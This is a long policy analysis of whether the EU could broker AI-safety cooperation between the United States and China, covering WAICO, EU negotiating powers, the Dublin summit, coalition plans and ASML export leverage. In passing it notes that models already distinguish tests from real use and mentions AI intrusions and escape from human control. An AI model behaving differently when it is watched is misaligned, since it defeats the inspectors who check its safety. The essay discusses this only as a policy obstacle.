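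Regnier's denial and the report could both be accurate if a Chinese diplomat raised the idea without sending a letter, an ordinary way to test the reaction. Regnier accepted that AI risks are global and require work with partners around the world. He said the EU does that work through the UN, the G7, the G20, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and, most recently, Pax Silica. Chinese officials would almost certainly have noticed his mention of Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain initiative that does not include China.

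China also made the offer to countries outside Europe. In June, before the launch, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that all parties were welcome, according to Zhao (2026) in *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*. In November, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, extended the welcome to the United States, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. Because the invitation was open to everyone, it provides very little evidence of whether Beijing would trust Europeans with a delicate message.

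### Joining, observing or staying out

Full membership of WAICO would do the most harm to the EU's relations with Washington. In August Reuters saw a draft letter from the US State Department to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI. The Straits Times' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* quotes the draft's warning that Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives". The draft did not name China, and The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* notes that Washington had not yet sent it. Membership would still be a considerable risk, because the EU has joined Pax Silica, its governments want access to American models, and American officials would probably see joining WAICO as a hostile act.

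Joining might gain the EU little in Beijing. It would be one of about forty members, including Russia and Belarus, which are both under EU sanctions. The organisation has its headquarters in Shanghai, and China is the depositary of its founding treaty. Chinese officials would welcome the EU's support, but the EU would lose any value it had to them as an outsider. It would also need to give Washington a very good reason for joining China's organisation while acting as a mediator.

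Observing would be less risky than joining, if WAICO's rules allow it. Specialists from the EU's AI Office could attend a meeting on model testing and skip the speeches about global governance. The American draft refers to "membership", so European lawyers could argue that observing doesn't breach it. But American officials might disregard the distinction, and Chinese state media could present a photograph of the European delegation as an endorsement.

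Staying out of WAICO does little damage to the EU's standing in Beijing. The Chinese foreign ministry opposes dividing countries into AI camps, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай се противопоставя на блоковата конфронтация в областта на изкуствения интелект* (2026), so it would be awkward for China to punish a government for declining to join one. More importantly, China agreed to the incident channel with the United States even though the United States is outside WAICO and had been preparing to warn other countries against belonging to both groups. If China will discuss AI accidents with the United States despite this, the EU doesn't need to join WAICO to be heard. The sensible course is to stay out and send specialists to any technical meeting that proves worthwhile.

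### Partner, market or declining power

Chinese commentary on Europe and AI is more varied than the official welcome suggests. Much of it appears in state media, so it is useful evidence of what officials are willing to see published, but not of what they say to one another.

At its warmest, Chinese commentary presents Europe as a partner. In June, the state newspaper China Daily reported at length on a Brussels forum held by the Shanghai-based China Europe International Business School (*Collaboration seen as key to shaping the future of AI*, 2026). The school's president, Wang Hong, said that no single "technological hegemon" should define AI development, and that China's scale and Europe's governance experience could together form a "balancing force". Charles Michel, a former president of the European Council who now teaches at the school, called for frameworks in which China and the EU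 could reduce risks and manage competition.

Wang's remark comes close to offering Europe a diplomatic role, but one alongside China. The only obvious candidate for the hegemon is the United States, so accepting the role would mean helping China balance American power. That is a legitimate policy for a third pole but a bad start for a broker, who also needs to be welcome in Washington.

State media also like to quote Europeans who admire China. For *Why China and Europe Must Collaborate on AI*, in the state magazine Beijing Review, Peng (2026) interviewed Jeppe Søe, a former deputy speaker of the Danish parliament. Søe rejects the idea of competing governance models and wants to work together on healthcare and climate. He may be right that an exchange of doctors or engineers is easier to arrange than a treaty. But the interview is evidence of what a Chinese editor wanted from a European,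 and healthcare is a much less sensitive subject than cyberweapons.

A harder view is that Europe is a market. Wang's *In the age of AI sovereignty anxiety*, a report in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, describes a Chinese academic's argument that the EU's technological sovereignty may prove an "illusion" in a world dominated by China and the United States. The academic urges Beijing to use Trump's second term to make Chinese products indispensable to middle powers. This closely resembles American thinking about Europe as a customer. It also makes the quarrel between Brussels and Washington an opportunity for Chinese sales, which doesn't require European diplomats to mediate between the Chinese and American capitals.

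The state-run Global Times was blunter after the EU leaders' meeting in Dublin in November, where Ukraine displaced AI as the main subject. Its opinion article *The AI summit that got derailed* (2026) argues that Europe is retreating in computing power, chips and models, and that "leverage at the negotiating table never relies on declarations". This is a strong argument against Europe as a third pole but a weaker one against Europe as a broker, because a broker needs discretion more than computing power. Oman, for example, had no nuclear programme when it hosted the Iran talks. The article also favours a stronger Europe that depends on no third party, which in practice means one less attached to the United States.

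Chinese scholars who study AI risk seem more interested in the United States and China than in Europe. The outline of a podcast on WAICO from Tsinghua CISS, where Xiao is deputy director, has a segment on practical US–China cooperation "under the WAICO framework". That would make China the host. American officials are unlikely to accept this, so a European venue might eventually look better to both sides. A European could make that argument to these scholars, but there is no clear sign that the scholars have been making it themselves.

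### Trade, chips and Russia

Day-to-day relations between China and the EU are poor. Infostart's *Kína nagyon komoly üzenetet küldött az EU-nak a gazdasági háborúban* (2026) reports that at the end of May the Commission described current trade and investment relations as unsustainable. China's commerce ministry replied that it expected Brussels to reject protectionism, but stressed that channels of communication remained open. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China and EU set up monitoring mechanism on trade flows* reports that a majority of EU leaders then agreed that cheap Chinese goods had caused a "China shock". The EU's trade deficit with China was close to €1 billion a day in 2025, and in May 2026 it was 15 per cent larger than a year earlier.

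Disputes over cars and steel don't have to stop Europe and China from talking about AI accidents. The United States and China have had worse disputes and still agreed to an incident channel. But China has less to fear from European AI than from American AI, so when relations with Brussels are bad, a Chinese official can drop the subject of AI and lose little.

Chinese export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, cars and weapons, show the same imbalance. China imposed them in its trade war with the United States, but they apply to every trading partner, so they also hit European manufacturers. The EU's chamber of commerce in China thinks the controls helped force Washington to negotiate, according to The Star's *Brussels must resist ‘passive’ role in US-China trade war, EU chamber urges* (2026). After Trump and Xi met, Beijing suspended its widest controls for a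 year, which gave European factories relief through a deal their governments had no part in.

China also has a grievance over chips. In July Xi criticised restrictions on the export of advanced chips. His main target was American policy, but the complaint also covers Dutch limits on the chipmaking machines ASML may sell to China. Chinese officials would probably raise those limits early with a European official who brought an AI safety proposal to Beijing.

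Russia is the most serious obstacle for Europeans. The EU has sanctioned Chinese companies for helping to supply Russia's war in Ukraine, which EU governments regard as a threat to their own security. A French or Polish minister can discuss both sanctions and AI incidents with a Chinese counterpart, but will have limited time and spend most of it on Ukraine. China may also ask for concessions on sanctions in return for cooperation on AI. Switzerland has more freedom here than an EU government, though it has adopted most of the EU's sanctions against Russia.

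### Whether a quarrel with Washington helps

Franklin argued in February 2026 that Europe's dispute with the Trump administration would make Europe more credible in Beijing. Some later events support this. The June order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models gave Europeans and Chinese a common complaint, and Blablová thinks such abrupt changes make China look like the steadier partner. Wang Hong's reference to a hegemon and the reported offer of a seat in WAICO suggest that Beijing saw an opportunity.

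But Beijing would benefit from a Europe at odds with the United States even without an agreement on AI. It might sell more models, face less coordinated chip controls and win more votes at the UN. Its friendly gestures toward Europe are therefore poor evidence that it wants a mediator. The EU also joined Pax Silica four months after Franklin wrote, so Brussels and Washington have turned out to be closer than the quarrel over Greenland suggested.

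How much Europe's distance from Washington helps depends on the task. If Beijing wanted help obtaining an American concession, it would look for a government that Trump listens to, and a Europe that had fallen out with him would be of little use. Independence is an advantage when checking facts after an accident, such as the imagined intrusion at a Chinese power company. A recent European quarrel with the Americans might make Chinese officials more willing to believe a Dutch or German specialist, even though both countries belong to NATO.

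Europeans also have knowledge that China might want. American companies that signed the EU's code of practice have promised to report serious incidents to the AI Office, so the office could learn of a failure that Beijing had not heard about. But it would need the company's consent, and probably the American government's, to share a report with China. Otherwise, companies would stop being candid and the White House would have a much better reason to distrust Europe. Europe's independence from Washington is therefore limited even here.

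China might show that it accepts a European role by asking for a European specialist to examine an incident, or by using a European capital to send a private proposal that it did not want to make to Washington directly. It might also accept a European definition of "incident" for use in the channel. Any of these would harm Beijing if the Europeans handled it badly, so each would be better evidence of trust than a warm article in China Daily or another invitation to Shanghai.

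## Whether Europe can speak with one voice

Premise 6 is that the EU's leaders and member states can act as one. The EU has two presidents and a foreign policy chief, and each of its 27 member states has its own foreign ministry, so a Chinese official who wanted to send Washington a private proposal through Europe would first have to decide whom to contact. A Swiss host could hold talks without any of them, but nobody can promise a change in EU law without the support of most of them.

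### Who could negotiate for the EU

António Costa, the President of the European Council, chairs the meetings of the 27 heads of state or government. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Costa*, he told reporters in November that he represents the Union on foreign and security policy at leaders' level, while the Commission represents it on other matters within the EU's powers. Below that level, the High Representative, Kaja Kallas, is responsible for foreign policy. A member state can also negotiate for itself.

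Who negotiates for Europe depends on what the agreement covers. Suppose Washington and Beijing invited the EU to join their incident channel and asked it to make developers report intrusions by their AI systems within 72 hours. The Commission would negotiate, because the AI Act already covers incident reporting. Ministers from the member states would have to authorise the talks and approve the result, normally by a qualified majority of at least 15 countries with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The European Parliament would probably have to consent too. France could not agree to such a clause alone, because a member state may not make international commitments that affect common EU rules.

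A promise to hold off retaliation until somebody had checked the facts would be a matter of foreign and security policy. Kallas would probably negotiate it, and the EU's 27 governments would have to approve it unanimously. A government with doubts can abstain and let the others go ahead, but any of them can block the text, so an outside power that disliked it would need to win over only one government.

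The two powers might also want to know what European intelligence services had learned about an intrusion. Each European government would decide for itself whether to tell them, because the Treaty on European Union makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state. Governments have kept this power partly because they answer to their own voters for defence, and partly because intelligence services share secrets only with services they trust. Their situations also differ. France has nuclear weapons, while Ireland and Austria belong to no military alliance. How far this power extends is open to argument, since the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security.

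Keeping an agreement informal would not avoid all of this. In 2016 the same court annulled a Commission decision to sign a non-binding text with Switzerland because the ministers had not approved it first. A non-binding AI agreement could face the same objection. Commission specialists can still comment on others' drafts without a mandate, which is one reason drafting suits the EU better than making promises.

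### Costa's questions for Dublin

EU leaders held their first meeting devoted to AI in November 2026, two years after the AI Act became law. When the plan became public in July, Semafor's *EU leaders to discuss AI later this year* cited Politico's explanation that AI had become a question of "national security and geopolitical influence", which was a good reason for the leaders to take it up themselves.

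Costa (2026), in *Informal meeting of Heads of State or Government of 13 November 2026*, invited EU leaders to Dublin. In one sentence on social media, quoted in The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week*, he said they would discuss how the EU could strengthen its competitiveness and "AI sovereignty", and how it could "contribute to international cooperation on AI governance".

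Two guests would speak in the morning. dnoticias.pt's *Líderes reúnem-se na próxima semana em Dublin para debater Inteligência Artificial* (2026) quotes the letter at length. Costa wanted Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, to cover Europe's place in the global AI industry, its dependence on foreign suppliers, and the energy and investment it would need to catch up. He also wanted to discuss how ordinary industries could use AI more.

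Geoffrey Hinton had a much wider brief, which included fundamental rights, the protection of children, democracy, Europe's social model, market concentration and cybersecurity. The leaders would also ask him how Europe could contribute to international cooperation on the safety of advanced AI. This was the closest Costa came to raising the idea of Europe as a broker, and it is a sensible question for a first discussion. But it shared one session with six other large subjects. Hinton, a computer scientist, could explain why a system might escape human control, but a diplomat who had dealt with both Washington and Beijing would have been a better person to ask how Europe could help prevent that.

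### From Hinton to Ukraine

The most detailed account of the mood in Dublin comes from Politico, as relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. Hinton, a Nobel laureate, warned the leaders that AI development could outrun humanity's ability to control it, and put the risk that it eventually causes human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. This estimate is one scientist's judgement, and there is no way to measure the risk. According to a European official, the discussion alternated between the threat to humanity and the economic benefits.

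Some leaders had shown little interest from the start. Latvia's prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, said on arrival that there were much more important things, meaning the choice of who should represent the EU in peace talks between Russia and Ukraine. A senior official admitted that the leaders would not pretend to be experts on AI. Politico took the invitation to outside speakers as a sign of the same weakness. That seems a little harsh, since leaders who know they lack expertise should consult people who have it.

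Ukraine was a late addition to the summit's programme. American envoys had flown to Dublin to meet President Volodymyr Zelenskiy after talks with Vladimir Putin in Moscow (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*). The leaders understandably turned to a war on their own continent, but AI would lose its place in the same way on most days. A European broker would need someone who could keep working on an incident agreement while 27 leaders dealt with something more urgent.

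The leaders made no decisions on AI and had not planned to. Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, said the meeting was meant to establish positions of principle for later stages, according to Calea Europeană's *Nicușor Dan, după primul summit în care liderii UE au discutat despre*. Much of the discussion was about economics, but Dan raised one problem related to the incident channel. He said somebody has to be responsible if several AI systems take part in a decision, no human checks every step, and the result is an accident. He found it very hard to see how to regulate for safety without slowing Europe in an economic race.

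Costa argued afterwards that Europe's experience with the AI Act put it in a position to help shape international standards, and named the G7, the G20 and the United Nations as places to do so, according to the Greek technology site Infocom. In September he had told the UN General Assembly that the UN should play a "central role" in setting them, as The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026) reports.

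Each of these forums has an obvious problem. France had announced the failure of its G7 safety group nine days before the Dublin meeting. The United States had voted against the UN's scientific panel. Britain, which is outside the EU, is preparing the next initiative at the G20. Costa described what the EU could contribute to meetings run by others, but not how it could help the United States and China settle anything between themselves.

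### What Europeans want from AI

Choosing a spokesman would be easier if European governments agreed on what to say. Their leaders have at least three aims for AI: building frontier models of their own, getting AI into factories and offices, and limiting catastrophic risk. These aims are partly compatible, but they compete for money and leaders' time.

They would also lead to different instructions for a negotiator. Suppose the United States and China were willing to delay the release of any model with dangerous hacking skills until outside testers had examined it, and wanted Europe to adopt the same rule. A government hoping to build a European champion would worry that the delay would hurt Mistral more than its richer competitors. One that mainly wanted its manufacturers to use the best available models would ask how long they would have to wait. A government chiefly concerned with catastrophe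 would probably accept at once and ask for better tests. The Commission would have to reconcile these positions before its negotiator could respond, and the other two delegations would have to wait while it did.

People outside government are also having this argument. In June a group of European AI researchers published *Europe 2031*, a scenario about how the continent could lose its technological sovereignty. The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* describes a split in the reaction between people who think Europe must accelerate to have any say in AI policy and others who think that would sacrifice its safety and sovereignty. Those who want to accelerate have a serious point about diplomacy, since the United States and China might listen more closely to Europe if it had frontier models, but it is unclear whether Europe could build them in time.

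Leaders agree that Europe should invest more, but they have not agreed who will pay. After Dublin, Ursula von der Leyen put the cost of technological sovereignty at €500 billion or more, according to The Brussels Times. Stanciuc reports that a dispute over competitiveness spending in the EU's next long-term budget was holding up the seven planned computing centres. Governments may find it even harder to agree on restrictions that hurt some of them more than others.

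### What leaders discussed in Paris

Political leaders met with eight companies at the Tech Creators meeting in Paris on 2 December: Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. Emmanuel Macron called it an urgent working session. According to RTVE, the meeting produced 14 proposals and eight technology projects, and the leaders backed a €50 billion European fund for strategic technologies. Macron singled out a European semiconductor centre, more computing capacity and AI for aviation.

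Even this group disagreed about priorities. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said that the next frontier would not necessarily be the most advanced models and that Europe should concentrate on using AI in industry. Mensch warned that Europe had two years to raise the capital and build the infrastructure to train models, or others would control its destiny. Macron wanted both, and said he was convinced that Europe could win the race.

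RTVE's long report mentions the risk to jobs but not any discussion of dangerous models. This is weak evidence of indifference, since a meeting with manufacturers was likely to focus on manufacturing. It is better evidence of where the follow-up will come from. The participants agreed to meet again in January to turn their promises into investments, so officials have projects to prepare and company executives waiting for answers. No comparable group is pursuing Costa's question about international safety.

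The meeting also showed how quickly a national interest can become part of Europe's position. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, strongly criticised the MATCH Act, a proposed American law that would make allies follow US limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China, which could hurt the Dutch company ASML. Jetten had good reason to object, and other Europeans may well agree with him. But if he and Macron also led talks on AI safety, American officials would wonder whether a European proposal was meant to prevent accidents or to protect ASML's sales.

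### The team for Ukraine

The best evidence that Europe can choose a negotiator came from the same meeting in Dublin. That Friday the leaders agreed on a European team for the Ukraine peace talks, consisting of the EU institutions, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) quotes Costa's demand that Europe speak with "one clear and united voice". The leaders were willing to include Britain, which is not an EU member, because they needed it.

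Putin had asked for a single person to negotiate for Europe. TRT Haber's *AB, Ukrayna müzakereleri için Avrupa'yı temsil edecek ekibi belirledi* reports that a journalist raised this with Costa, noting that Kallas already held the EU's foreign policy post. Costa replied that Trump had two envoys and Ukraine three or four, so a team was quite normal. He was right that a team can speak with one voice if its members agree beforehand. His answer also showed that having a High Representative does not settle who represents the EU on a sufficiently important subject.

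Small groups have acted for Europe before, as France, Germany and Britain did with Iran, and they could do so on AI. A useful team might include France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain, with the Commission there to speak for the AI Act. It would have most of Europe's frontier expertise and would control ASML's exports, without needing 27 governments to agree on every sentence. Smaller countries would complain, but they might accept the arrangement if the Commission kept them informed and the team could not commit them without their consent.

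European governments would find it harder to speak with one voice on AI than on Ukraine. They broadly agree about the war and would provide much of the money and many of the security guarantees after a settlement, so they can insist on a seat at the talks. In talks on AI, they would have a weaker claim to a seat and agree less among themselves. The Ukraine team will also be defending Europe's own interests, which a broker would have to put aside.

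Elections are a further risk. Antena 3 notes that several large EU countries vote in 2027 and that Marine Le Pen's party is preparing to take power in France. A team built around a few leaders could lose its most active member before the work is done. Permanent officials at the Commission could continue the work if they had been given a mandate.

### An envoy or a negotiating mandate

The EU already has a special envoy for industrial AI. Von der Leyen appointed Jim Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, to the post in 2026. At the Paris meeting, he presented a report with a plan for the next 12 to 18 months. His work shows what an envoy can do with a defined task, a deadline and an audience of leaders. An envoy for AI safety would need all three, and should preferably have no connection with a company that sells AI.

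If Kallas proposes it, ministers can appoint a special representative for foreign policy. The representative could visit Washington and Beijing regularly, find out what each would accept as a definition of "incident", and report to the 27 governments. But a European with no power to promise anything might struggle to get meetings, particularly in Washington, where officials had just turned down the French plan.

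A mandate also has a precedent. In November 2022 EU ministers authorised the Commission to negotiate the Council of Europe's AI treaty, whose exemptions for defence and national security left the member states' most sensitive powers untouched. A mandate on AI incidents could likewise let the Commission negotiate a common definition, a reporting deadline and a procedure for warning the country whose computers an AI system had entered, while leaving military responses and secret intelligence to national governments. Ministers could adopt most of that by qualified majority.

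The leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027, at the castle of Alden Biesen in Belgium. That meeting will also be informal, so they would not adopt a mandate there, but they could ask the Commission to propose one. Costa said in an early December speech that the European Council should settle the hardest political differences and not try to decide everything, according to The Brussels Times' *EU faces crossroads on enlargement, AI, and economy, Costa warns*. On AI incidents, the leaders face the political choice of whether the EU should have a role at all. If they want it to, specialists could start on the definition in February, four months before the Geneva summit.

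## Europe as a third pole

Europe would be a third pole if it could get Washington or Beijing to change its policy on AI risk by doing or threatening something. For example, Beijing might make Chinese laboratories test whether their models could help someone develop biological weapons, because China would otherwise lose something only Europeans could supply. A mandate to define an AI incident would make the EU more useful to both governments, but it would not make Europe a third pole, because they could still ignore the EU.

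Europe could influence American AI companies, or become independent of them, without changing American policy. The American companies that signed the EU's code of practice may test their models more carefully because of it, but their government has not changed its policy. Most plans for a coalition around Europe aim at independence. If European hospitals could switch to a European model on the day Washington cut off the American ones, Europeans would be much safer, but American policy on dangerous models would stay the same.

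### Plans for a coalition

ECFR wants the EU to start its club with countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Members would fund research together, preferably on cheaper routes to advanced AI than the one American companies have taken. They would also pool computing power, so that a Canadian laboratory could pay to use a European computing centre and Europeans could use Canadian machines. Later they would offer poorer countries an alternative to American and Chinese AI.

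The club would agree on common rules last, if at all. ECFR is probably right that most middle powers care more about innovation than regulation, and that a club built around governance would struggle to recruit Japan or India. But leaving rules until last would mean the club had no common policy on catastrophic risk while it was building its models. ECFR comes closest to discussing such risk when it lists protection against cyberattacks among the reasons for wanting access to frontier models.

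CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) focuses more on rules. It compares governments by how tightly the state controls AI and how much power a few companies hold. China combines tight control with companies that serve the state's aims, and CERRE thinks the United States has been moving towards that model since 2025. The EU regulates a small number of very powerful foreign firms. CERRE recommends a "countermodel" with moderate state control and many competing developers, which the EU would build with Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore. Competition law would limit the power of the largest companies, and governments would encourage open-weight models.

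More competition would make European customers less dependent on any one supplier, but for catastrophic risk the plan is a gamble. CERRE itself acknowledges that authorities find it harder to see what is going on when power is spread among many firms. Regulators can send testers to five laboratories but not to five hundred, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous. (Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that gave the project support or input. CERRE says they bear no responsibility for its contents.)

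The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has published two further plans. One, *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* (2025), covers the "stack" of things AI depends on, from minerals and chips to data centres, models and applications. No country, including the United States, controls all of it, so Europe would concentrate on the layers where it is strong and find partners for the others, such as South Korea, where Samsung could supply chips for running trained models. Supporters of "EuroStack", a European version of the idea, want to invest €300 billion over ten years.

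Brookings would ideally like the United States to join the third stack as well. That might benefit American companies and everyone else. But it is hard to see how a coalition that included the United States would make Washington change its policy.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) focuses on finding customers for middle powers' AI companies. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and building works, 200 times the public money on offer for the EU's planned computing centres. If European, Japanese and South Korean governments promised to buy a fixed share of the AI for their power grids, railways and hospitals from one another's companies, those companies could borrow against the contracts. They could then start building before they had other customers, much as Airbus did with its first aircraft orders. Gaia-X, a European attempt to build a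 shared cloud, never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. It had a standards association but little capital and nobody responsible for delivering a product.

The coalition's first project could build on Noetra, a Japanese venture that develops AI for robots and has 44 investors. Even Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Washington would still have leverage over it. Brookings estimates that a credible effort would cost several hundred billion dollars, and acknowledges that the most plausible European and national funds could supply only tens of billions.

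Safety is part of this plan mainly as a selling point. A hospital might pay extra for a system that is reliable and subject to a friendly country's laws. Such a system could protect the hospital from sabotage or a sudden loss of service, but it would not stop an AI laboratory elsewhere from releasing a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

Forethought, a research organisation, comes closest to a plan for influencing how others build the most advanced AI. Middle powers would first keep as much economic and military leverage as they could, partly by insisting on the same commercial access to frontier models that American companies get. They would then use that leverage to ensure that any superintelligence refused to help the United States or China disempower them. This addresses one particular catastrophic risk, that whoever owns the most powerful AI can dominate everybody else. The result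 would be hard to check, because models already distinguish tests from real use. A European inspector might see a system refuse in a test and learn little about what it would do in a crisis.

### What twenty governments have enacted

A coalition that wanted to influence Washington and Beijing on AI risk would need rules that its members could apply together. Schwab and colleagues show that the potential members are far from having such rules. Between June and late July 2026, the five researchers searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, and found 101 documents that deal with general-purpose AI. They recorded what each document requires on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where a full search found nothing.

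Language models helped extract most of the records, and researchers checked each one against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for each country. The method leaves out defence and national security, and it measures other countries partly against ideas taken from the EU's own AI Act, so it was likely to make the EU look thorough.

Even allowing for that, the differences are large. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of the binding provisions, and ten of the 20 jurisdictions have none. No binding rule in force outside the EU requires companies that build general-purpose models to report serious AI incidents.

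The prohibitions are also poorly suited to preventing catastrophes. Of the 127 that the researchers found, 90 ban a particular use of AI, 13 ban a harmful result, and only 24 concern what a system can do. A government can enforce a ban on using AI to make fake campaign videos after someone makes one. Waiting until someone has used AI to make a biological weapon would be too late, so that rule has to apply to the model's abilities before release. None of the 127 prohibitions specifies how capable a model must be for the prohibition to apply.

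Counting laws understates what some governments can do. Japan has no binding law in any of the four areas, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies treat ministry guidance as something to obey. 11 of the 20 jurisdictions already have an AI safety institute or similar body that can evaluate models, though only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. Schwab and colleagues point out that the other governments could fill this gap one by one, without waiting for an international agreement. If they all refused to buy a model that had failed the same test, they would have more influence over its developer than any of them has alone.

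### Who controls ASML's machines

The lever Europeans mention most often is ASML. Its machines use light to print circuits onto silicon, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. ASML is the only company that sells the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes nearly all of Nvidia's chips, owned more than half of the world's EUV machines at the end of 2023, according to Brookings. A government that could control the supply of these machines would have some power over AI development in both the United States and China.

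The Dutch government issues the export licences, but the United States has strongly influenced them for years. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, reports that the Dutch government blocked ASML's first EUV sale to China at the last minute in 2019, under heavy American pressure. Chinese manufacturers then bought older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, spending more than $13 billion on them between 2024 and early 2026. They can print finer patterns than these machines normally allow by exposing each silicon wafer several times. The process costs more and yields fewer working chips, but it is good enough for Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

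Brookings notes that American export rules already cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would extend this control. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they did not, the US Commerce Department could claim authority over foreign machines that contain American technology. The bill would also end the servicing of machines already in China.

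Cutting off servicing would be the fastest way to use this leverage. A ban on new sales would leave Chinese factories with the DUV machines they already have, thought to number more than 300, but those machines need spare parts and software updates. A servicing cutoff might also be the surest way to lose the leverage permanently. Critics of the bill told the Dutch press that Chinese companies could respond by taking the machines apart and copying them, so threatening a cutoff may be more useful than imposing one.

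The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It called the bill's reach over ASML's Chinese sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The Dutch have a good case, but it concerns their sovereignty and ASML's income. There is no sign that they want to tie export licences to how China or the United States manages AI risk.

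Using ASML against the United States would be even harder. Europeans would have to withhold machines from the factories that make American companies' chips, which would hurt TSMC, ASML and every European business that relies on American AI. Brookings advises against using such positions to apply any pressure, because doing so would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid.

China can retaliate too. IO+ reports that Beijing has adopted decrees threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions. ASML could then break Chinese law by obeying American law. It has up to $9 billion in Chinese sales at risk.

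### Closing the European market

The EU's other lever is access to its market. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can demand information from a developer, run its own tests, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. These powers apply equally to Chinese and American companies that want European customers.

They do not affect both countries equally, however. Most Europeans who use AI use American models, so American companies have more to lose. A Chinese laboratory can survive on revenue from its home market. It can also publish an open-weight model, which the Commission could not withdraw once people had downloaded it.

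The larger problem is whether anyone would believe the threat. In June, European leaders were asking Washington for access to Anthropic's best models. If the Commission withdrew those models, ministers would be under pressure to reverse the decision within days, and the developer would know it. The threat of a fine is more credible, but a company that thinks it is competing for leadership of AI may pay the fine rather than comply.

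### A penalty with invented numbers

A simple game helps show when pressure of this kind would work. Suppose the United States and China can each race to build more powerful AI or show restraint. The numbers are invented, and in each pair the American result comes first.

| | China shows restraint | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States shows restraint** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **The United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

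Each power does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing brings a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. So both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Suppose Europe can impose a penalty of 1.5 on either power if it races. A power that races alone then gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if both held back. If the other power is racing, it gets 0.5 by racing too, less than the 1 it would get by holding back. Both powers therefore hold back and get 3 each, and Europe never has to impose the penalty. Any penalty above 1 would work, because without one, racing gains a power only 1, whatever the other does. Both governments ought to welcome the penalty, since without it both would race and get 2 each.

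The result is very different if the penalty applies only to the United States. The United States still does better by holding back, but China faces no penalty, so it races and gets 4, leaving the United States with 1. The United States had 2 before Europe got involved, so it will fight the penalty, and it would come out ahead by giving up anything less than 1 to have the penalty removed.

A small penalty is no better. If Europe reduces the US payoff by only 0.5, the United States keeps racing and ends up with 1.5. The world is no safer, and the US government has a new grievance against the EU.

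The example leaves out that governments can race to different degrees, that they interact repeatedly, and that Europe would need to know who was racing, which nobody can reliably check. But it gives a reasonable way to judge the two European levers.

Restricting access to the European market would mainly hurt American companies, so the American government has good reason to resist. The penalty may also be smaller than those Washington could impose in return. Brookings suggests that Washington might respond to a middle-power coalition that displeased it by putting conditions on advanced chips, tightening the terms of cloud contracts, using security ties to discourage members from taking part, or invoking the trade law it uses to restrict semiconductor imports. Europe depends on the United States for chips, cloud services and security.

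China cannot buy an EUV machine from ASML however carefully its laboratories behave, so the restrictions don't specifically penalize racing. In the game, they lower China's payoff by the same amount in every outcome, which leaves racing as its better choice. Export controls may slow China down, as intended, but they would give it a reason to accept limits only if someone offered to relax them in return for restraint.

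The best case for a European pole would combine the two sources of leverage. The European Commission would make access to the EU market depend on American restraint, and the Dutch government would make the servicing of DUV machines depend on Chinese restraint. Each power would then have something to lose and could see that the other did too. This would require the Commission and the Dutch government to act together for years. It would also require the US government to tolerate European engineers keeping Chinese chip factories running as a reward for good behaviour, which members of Congress from both parties are trying to outlaw.

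### The critics of middle-power pressure

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that AI safety advocates should stop trying to use middle powers to govern American developers from abroad. In his view, this approach worked best when few people were paying attention. Officials could write demanding rules, companies would build their compliance systems around them, and by the time politicians noticed, the rules were hard to remove. The EU's data protection law benefited from this. AI is now a central political issue, so a developer that finds a European rule too burdensome can ask the White House for help.

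Leicht also thinks the attempt does harm. American opponents of AI regulation can call it "European-style", which makes it harder for Americans to argue for safety rules of their own. In Europe, campaigners lose ministers' attention by asking governments to spend their limited influence in Washington on a benefit for the whole world. Using Europe's place in the chip supply chain as leverage would be "economically suicidal", though Leicht fears that a government in enough trouble might do it anyway. He credits the campaign groups Conjecture and ControlAI with being honest about what real pressure would involve, which in his account includes threatening to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. He doubts that any coalition would hold together under that strain, because each member would gain by leaving.

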